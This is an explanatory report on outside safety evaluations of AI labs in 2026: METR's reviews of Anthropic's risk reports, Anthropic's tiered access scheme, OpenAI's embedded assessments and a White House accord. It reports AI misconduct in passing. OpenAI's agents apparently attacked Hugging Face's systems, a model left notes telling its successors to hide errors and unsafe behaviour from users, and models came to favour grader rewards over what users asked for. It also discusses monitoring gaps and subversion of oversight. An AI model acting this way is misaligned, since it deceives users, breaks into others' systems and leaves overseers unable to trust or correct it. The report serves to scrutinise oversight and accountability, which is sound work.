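Anthropic started with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it published alongside an internal review and one by METR. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

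METR's main job was to check an argument. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, then followed up in writing and in interviews with staff. It asked, for example, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

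METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might follow a bad goal "instinctively", without writing anything suspicious in its chain-of-thought, so Anthropic's tests could have missed it, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions, so the review improved the report before it was published.

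Anthropic also asked METR to assess its redactions publicly, so that readers would have the opinion of a reviewer that had seen the deleted text. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and considered whether the stated reasons were sound, the deletions were worth the loss of transparency, and any of its disagreements with the report were affected. It found the deletions fairly small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

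For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) read two successive versions of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and it later recorded that it had received answers to more than two dozen questions. In March it also published the results of its three-week exercise at Anthropic, which found several new weaknesses in the company's systems for monitoring its agents.

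The May review was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, the danger that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can manage. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and wording, and because people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

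This result was useful because readers have little reason to trust a reviewer who always agrees with the company. In August, Anthropic invited METR back to study the same subject in far more depth. But in all these reviews, METR was responding to a case Anthropic had made.

### Amodei's pledge and the talks that followed

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later.

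In private negotiations, both companies were reportedly still demanding strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters, which broke the story on 13 October, that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had been told they would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. This reply partly confirms the Reuters report, since a right to approve reports is strict control by most standards.

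OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports, but it could still have a good deal of control over them, because its standard practice is to redact confidential information. By deleting confidential passages, a company can remove the evidence for an embarrassing conclusion without formally rejecting the report. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

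The companies told evaluators that they feared leaks. Someone who spends months inside one AI company learns things that its rivals would want to know, and may later work inside one of those rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either could reduce the risk of leaks. But an engineer is likely to be less candid about a safety problem when a colleague is listening, and there are too few experienced evaluators to easily reserve a separate team for each company.

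METR takes its own precautions, sorting information into six levels of confidentiality that range from public to material it keeps from most of its own staff (METR, 2026). But in August it disclosed that someone had stolen a key to its account for public models earlier in the year, and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. So the companies' worry is reasonable even if they trust everyone at METR.

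A fact is harder to handle when it is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes its models improve twice as fast with the same computing power. Competitors would want to copy the method, but the public would also want to know about it, because everyone, including the company, would have half as long to prepare for more dangerous models. An evaluator could report the faster progress and leave out the method, but outside experts would then struggle to judge whether the speed-up was real or likely to last.

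This had already come up on a small scale in the 2025 review. To judge whether Opus 4 was a dramatic leap over an earlier model, METR needed to know roughly how much more computing it had used, after allowing for better algorithms. Anthropic considered the estimate commercially sensitive and redacted it. METR accepted the redaction, and at METR's suggestion the public report included a statement that METR had seen the figure. This kind of compromise works when one number is missing, but much less well when most of the evidence is secret.

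### The three tiers

Anthropic announced its new access system on 15 October. According to CNA, the system has three tiers, and evaluators in higher tiers learn more and have more freedom to publish.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Narrow investigations | Not specified | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Information | Least | More than in the first tier | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see |
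| Anthropic's approval to publish | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Redactions | Anthropic can withhold approval | Allowed | Allowed in narrowly defined categories |
| Right to object publicly to redactions | None announced | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator named in October | SecureBio | None | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological disasters, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. There is good reason to check a biology review before publication, since a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic's right to approve the review also lets it block criticism that contains nothing dangerous. A right to remove hazardous details would have dealt with the safety problem.

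Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to do careful work, and perhaps also a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, which makes that decision. Anthropic has not said what an evaluator must do to move up a tier. Published criteria, such as a record of handling secrets safely, would help show that an evaluator that criticizes Anthropic could still qualify.

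Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is probably in the first tier, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Anthropic said in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, whose work would include testing Anthropic's models and checking whether they behave as intended. In October Anthropic said only that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Those limits rule out the third tier for now, and the first is more likely than the second because Anthropic wants to approve the reports of new evaluators.

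Anthropic also expects evaluators to be competent and independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists holding shares in the developer and receiving funding from it as examples of disqualifying ties. A nonprofit that refuses payment, like METR, can meet the independence condition more easily than a commercial firm such as Faculty. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

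### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic uses "employee-level access" to mean access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. This is narrower than it may sound, because the researchers who train the models probably know many things those teams do not. It is still a large change from the earlier reviews, because METR's six employees can look for relevant documents themselves instead of asking Anthropic to find them, and may come across problems they would not have known to ask about.

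Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. After OpenAI's dismissals that month, this may matter as much as the laptops, because an Anthropic engineer who tells METR about a weak safeguard can point to the company's instructions if a manager complains.

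Press accounts disagree about the restrictions on customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to the first version of Reuters' story, as carried by CNA, Anthropic could redact this information from METR's reports. According to a later version, which also appears in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR could not access it at all.

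The difference could affect METR's conclusions. If METR can see a model's architecture, it can take the architecture into account even if it cannot write about it. Otherwise, it might miss a change that lets the model do more of its thinking internally, which would make the model harder for anyone to monitor by reading its chain of thought. Similarly, if Anthropic's lawyers ran the investigation of a serious incident, the most informative records might be privileged, and METR could not read them.

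METR has much stronger publication rights than before. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, and can require redactions only in defined categories. METR can say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal for such terms, which also called for private interviews with staff.

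A right to object is useful mainly because it changes the company's incentives. In the joint pilot of early 2026, companies could delete interesting details without readers learning of it. Under the new agreement, Anthropic has to expect METR to tell the public about any deletion METR considers unreasonable. Readers still won't know what the deleted passage contained, and they will have to decide which side to believe.

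### What METR has published since

METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement, but none is known to have used the new access. Its 20 October review, on the danger of models pursuing the wrong goals in high-stakes settings, began under the older terms. METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's August risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to a summary in TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

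The other two came out on 5 November and dealt with automated research. The first reviewed the relevant section of the August risk report. The second, much more ambitious, was METR's own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that work on this assessment began well before the embedded evaluations promised in September and is separate from them.

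The assessment tested Anthropic's public claim in August that it had not reached a threshold it had set for itself. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold is the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

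Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the question for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They studied unreleased models' test scores, computing use, staff numbers and internal analyses, and interviewed about 15 people. According to the assessment, as quoted in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speed-up met with METR often and helped with data and analysis.

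METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

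METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

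Access to internal data let METR correct an estimate that Anthropic had published, which it could not have done by testing only public models. Anthropic's estimate, given in the documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator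 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it made Anthropic sound further from its threshold than its own evidence suggested.

Readers of the assessment cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. It disclosed redactions in the public version, including in the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether progress is about to slow. METR found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said its understanding had changed several times and it was not confident. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

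McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument about risk is serious, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no interest in profit. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions served which purpose.

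For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its own findings depended on it. The October agreement is supposed to limit redactions to narrow categories. Of the reported examples, only model architecture would obviously cover information that might help a competitor. If the full list is as narrow as those examples suggest, Anthropic could not redact a report as extensively under the new terms. By December there was no public sign of a report showing how the agreement works in practice.

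The assessment has put Anthropic under some pressure to act, though METR cannot require it to. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would report on where it stood against its policy and adopt new safety and security measures.

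### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that this comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote. He warned that the result could be "sampling error dressed up as assurance", because he expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

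The November assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's time to study one question. As a rough estimate, a team of six working at that rate could complete perhaps ten such studies a year if it did nothing else, and each would need considerable help from Anthropic's staff. That is enough to examine the main dangers in a risk report, but not enough to check every safeguard, incident and new model while the company keeps changing them.

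Krell is therefore right that METR cannot vouch for Anthropic as a whole, but six people can still find important things. One METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. METR should say which parts of the company it has examined, so that readers do not assume it approves of the rest. Krell preferred the agreement to no agreement, and suggested that Anthropic should let in more evaluators as its models become more capable.

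The comparison with banks is weakest on power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the law requires it to show them its records. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. It announced no minimum period, so it can presumably end the arrangement. METR is freer to disclose its findings, however, because American bank examiners generally have to keep their findings about a particular bank confidential.

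Ending the agreement would bring Anthropic unwelcome scrutiny. It announced METR's access prominently while preparing to sell shares to the public, and journalists and investors would ask what METR had found. This protects METR better than the terms of the joint pilot, under which a company could leave without anyone noticing. The protection is weaker against smaller steps, such as slower answers to questions or a decision not to renew after a quiet year. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with such privileged access "know that it comes at a cost". METR criticised Anthropic in May and November, which suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far, but as far as anyone outside knows, Anthropic did not threaten to withdraw its access in either case.

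## OpenAI's embedded assessments and the gap from its pledge

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations would carry out embedded assessments. The assessors will see training records and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see, but under limits that few employees doing similar work would face.

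### The pledge and the principles

TheZvi dates Altman's pledge to 12 September, the day Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and describes it as a response to Anthropic's. Altman's phrase doesn't specify which employees' access evaluators would get, and an engineer who trains models has different access from a salesperson. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a more precise statement METR made in October, that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

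On 22 September OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document named four areas for assessment and seven principles for how assessors should work. Ahmad began by defining a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, such as "this model does not try to switch off its monitoring". The company should state which risks and conditions the claim covers, and what it assumes. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and includes a statement of the remaining risk.

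OpenAI wanted several assessors to examine its safety cases, each taking the parts that suited its expertise. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether training rewarded deception, and whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case. Assessors would also test OpenAI's safeguards with gray-box access, to see whether users could bypass them or obtain serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also wanted realistic tests of its agents, including how they behave around access controls.

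The document called for giving assessors enough access to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. If OpenAI had done all of this in November, critics would have had much less to object to.

### The four assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its own agreement.

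Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate subversion, here meaning a model secretly undermining the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports similar behaviour at OpenAI during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

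Apollo will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims support one another. Because models can recognise a test, Apollo needs records of their behaviour in ordinary use. But those records would offer little reassurance if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which Apollo had published on 1 October, lists nearly the same four claims as ones that every developer must be able to make with confidence. It is therefore to the programme's credit that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo investigate questions that Apollo itself considers important.

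For the work on training, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Apollo will be able to question these checkpoints and read the model's reasoning during training alongside the rewards it received. If OpenAI's scoring system rewarded a model for deceiving it, Apollo could find the episode directly instead of inferring it from the finished model's behaviour. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

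**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can sample the model's checkpoints, records of its attempts, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can change its searches as it learns more.

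This should fill part of a gap in the Hugging Face investigation, whose terms excluded earlier incidents in training. But OpenAI admits in a footnote that the new scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to TheZvi. Finding no problems in one run, even the largest, would provide little evidence about models that OpenAI trained differently, or about what its agents do once its staff start using them.

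OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the pilot METR and Redwood ran in the summer, but the two sides had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the programme.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether its models are aligned. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its staff will review selected tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended), along with many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. They can also run some of their own tests on a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chain-of-thought.

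This work is useful because a weak test can be worse than none if it convinces OpenAI that a deceptive model is honest. Its main drawback is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If the tests work well on a released model but fail on a newer internal one, the public will learn only about the success. METR's joint pilot in the spring was better in this respect because METR could publish conclusions about four companies' internal agents.

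Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. TheZvi quotes OpenAI as expecting it to last about eight weeks, cover more models, and include information on how test results affect release decisions. That information could be the most valuable part, because even excellent tests don't protect people if executives ignore the results.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

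TheZvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he seems right. Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying, may well help make the models safer, but its job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, so the public should not count it as a fourth independent check.

### From agreed scope to published report

OpenAI wrote its protocols for the programme with input from the assessors. Apollo and Transluce have described terms that show how these protocols work in practice.

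An engagement begins with an agreement on its scope. Apollo's covers particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it might look bad. Apollo may find that promise hard to enforce, since it cannot always tell whether OpenAI withheld a file to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

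The scope can change during the work. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, since a careless assessor could expose a model's weights. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, objects that an investigation is not truly independent if the company approves the investigators. The objection would be much stronger if OpenAI rejected a qualified critic. Transluce could reduce the concern by reporting any rejections.

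The protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Conflict disclosures tell OpenAI or the public about, for example, an assessor's ties to other companies. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before taking a job in which they could exploit what they have learned. In the October talks over access, AI companies had worried about evaluators moving between competitors. But a long wait could deter good researchers from becoming assessors, because so many jobs in the field are at those companies.

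The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices. Transluce, which takes no payment, will use devices and computing that OpenAI provides. This setup makes leaks less likely, but OpenAI could probably see which files an assessor opens and which searches they run. An assessor following up a suspicion might reveal it to OpenAI before finding the evidence.

When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep the most serious ones from the board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so an outside arbitrator would be more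 convincing.

OpenAI reads the report before publication and can request redactions. It also gets a disclosure period, an idea borrowed from computer security, where researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before making it public. This delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke a promise, because publishing that finding would help no attacker and delaying it would mainly spare the company embarrassment.

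Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge its work. Apollo calls the right to describe its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer's monitoring pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted anything.

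### When an employee reports a problem

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor over lunch that her team switched off monitoring for some internal agents for nine days because it was slowing the team down. This weakens the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because nobody was watching those agents for it on those days.

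If the engineer is not on the approved list, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. OpenAI may agree, since it says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But she might not want her managers to know she approached an outsider, especially after the dismissals in October. She could reasonably decide to say nothing more, and the assessor would have only a rumour.

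If she is on the list, the assessor can question her properly. Apollo still can't publish her account on her word alone, so it would look for the gap in OpenAI's monitoring records. If the agreed scope includes those agents and dates, Apollo could find the gap and report it as its own discovery. OpenAI might then ask Apollo to redact confidential details, such as what the agents were working on, but not to redact the whole finding just because it was embarrassing.

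If the records were missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo would ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirmed that the monitoring was off, Apollo could publish that fact. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. For example, it might write that it could not establish whether monitoring had been continuous. But Apollo presumably could not mention the nine days, so readers would not know whether OpenAI had refused to confirm something trivial or something alarming.

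Transluce also could not publish a result about an internal-only model, even if it had documents proving the problem. It could still include the result in its report to the Safety and Security Committee.

It is reasonable to require some confirmation before publishing a serious accusation, because the engineer might have misunderstood what happened or be repeating gossip. But OpenAI controls most of the evidence that could confirm her account. A fairer rule would let the assessor publish a serious allegation that OpenAI declined to confirm or deny, as long as the assessor clearly labelled it as unverified and did not identify the employee.

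### Pledge and programme compared

The table uses METR's reading of employee-like access, which is the access of an employee who studies similar questions. In the left-hand column, only code and infrastructure come from METR, which qualified them with "ideally". The rest is an interpretation of what such an employee would normally have.

| | Employee-like access | The November programme |
|---|---|---|
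| Conversations | Colleagues generally, without a special list | Only employees OpenAI has approved, in Apollo's case |
| Internal messages | The company's Slack, its messaging tool | No Slack for any assessor |
| Code, models and data | Whatever similar work requires | Selected items within an agreed scope |
| Following up a new problem | Usually possible | May need OpenAI's permission |
| Time | Open-ended | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
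| OpenAI's safety commitments | Able to notice when practice departs from policy | No assessment devoted to checking this |

The assessors can publish their conclusions, which employees normally cannot do. Otherwise the programme falls well short of the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

The lack of Slack access matters because internal messages often show what people knew and when. If an agent behaved dangerously, a report written afterwards might describe how OpenAI fixed the problem, while the messages might show that an engineer had warned about it a month earlier and that her manager had told her to carry on. An assessor who cannot search the messages has to know whom to ask, and depends on that person being on the list and remembering the conversation accurately.

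A more serious omission is that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. Apollo could find that a model shows no sign of subversion, and Transluce that OpenAI's tests are excellent, even if staff routinely started using new models before the tests were finished. TheZvi regards checking whether a company follows its own safety practices as the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI seemed to agree in September, when it wanted assessors to ask whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case.

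OpenAI may have legal reasons for caution. ITPro reports that California sued the company at about the time of the announcement, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A published finding that OpenAI had ignored its own rules could help the state's case. There is no evidence that this risk influenced the scope of the assessments, and the assessors began negotiating with OpenAI well before November. But the risk would give almost any company's lawyers a reason to prefer studies of models to studies of management.

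### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI's descriptions of the four engagements fit her reading. They mention researchers who can give context to Apollo and Transluce, but mention none for METR. Goodfire will work closely with OpenAI's researchers, but more to help them than to question them.

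Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's engagement extremely narrow. But he also considered the four projects reasonable collaborations, and thought them good if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards broader assessments. This seems the fairest judgement of the programme. METR's study of a huge training run could be very informative, and it would have attracted little criticism if Altman had promised only such a study.

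The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were harsher, arguing that the programme's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants and that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

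The published terms support much of what Balesni and Korbak say, though they have an obvious grievance against OpenAI. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under September's White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments of safety controls, but did not mention Altman's pledge. Nor did it say when assessors would get the remaining access, which it could easily have done if it still intended to keep the pledge.

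OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Ahmad said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Starting with pilots is sensible because neither side knows which arrangements will work, and widening access is easier than repairing a serious leak.

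The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. There were none in September either, when Altman made his promise, and Anthropic announced much broader access for METR in October without waiting for them. Evaluators had also made proposals that OpenAI could have adopted, including AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work. OpenAI could at least say in the coming months which restrictions it considers temporary.

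### Why Apollo accepted

Apollo had called for more access than the pilot provided. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, it argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has. The next day, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Seven weeks later it agreed to a pilot with selected staff, limited periods and no access to Slack.

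According to UA.News, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. In earlier joint research, Apollo and OpenAI tested training methods meant to prevent scheming, and found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users ask for. The pilot lets Apollo look for similar problems in the records of OpenAI's actual training and internal use.

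Apollo was probably right to accept, because refusing would have upheld its principle but left it knowing much less. Access to checkpoints and internal records will let it look for dangers that arise before release and see how models behave outside tests. Apollo will learn less about OpenAI's procedures, since in the pilot it will study the monitoring of models but not the company's wider safety management.

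OpenAI may treat Apollo's participation as proof that it has kept its promise. Apollo can counter this by stating prominently in both reports what it asked for and did not get. It must also be willing to turn down a second engagement on the same terms, or OpenAI will have little reason to improve them.

The results are not yet available. Transluce's six weeks should end around mid-January 2027, and it will then still have to prepare its report for publication. Apollo did not announce a start date, but its four months would last until mid-March even if its team had begun on the day of the announcement. By then, Transluce and OpenAI intend to be working on their follow-on assessment. They have agreed on broader access for it but not yet on the details.

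## The White House accord: outside auditors without a legal duty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator check its safety controls. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give evaluators access, so the accord mattered most for the other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. But no law requires the companies to keep the promise, and by early December none of those four was known to have announced an auditor.

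According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign. Both companies also develop AI models, so the accord does not cover the whole American industry.

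### The four layers

The accord is about a page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
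2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

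The first layer covers training, so a company cannot wait until just before release to start monitoring a model. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model. If a company took the word to mean public release, it could leave an agent that only its engineers use outside the controls, and the auditor would have nothing to check for that agent.

The fourth layer could help when managers ignore a warning. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor could take such a warning to directors who do not run the company. How much this helps will depend on the board. At Meta, for example,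 Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors could find it hard to overrule him.

### What the outside auditor has to check

A control can operate as intended and still be inadequate. Suppose a company requires its staff to review every alert about an AI agent within 72 hours. An auditor checks 200 randomly chosen past alerts and finds that staff reviewed them all on time, so the company passes. But July's attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days, so an agent could finish a similar attack before staff had to review the first alert.

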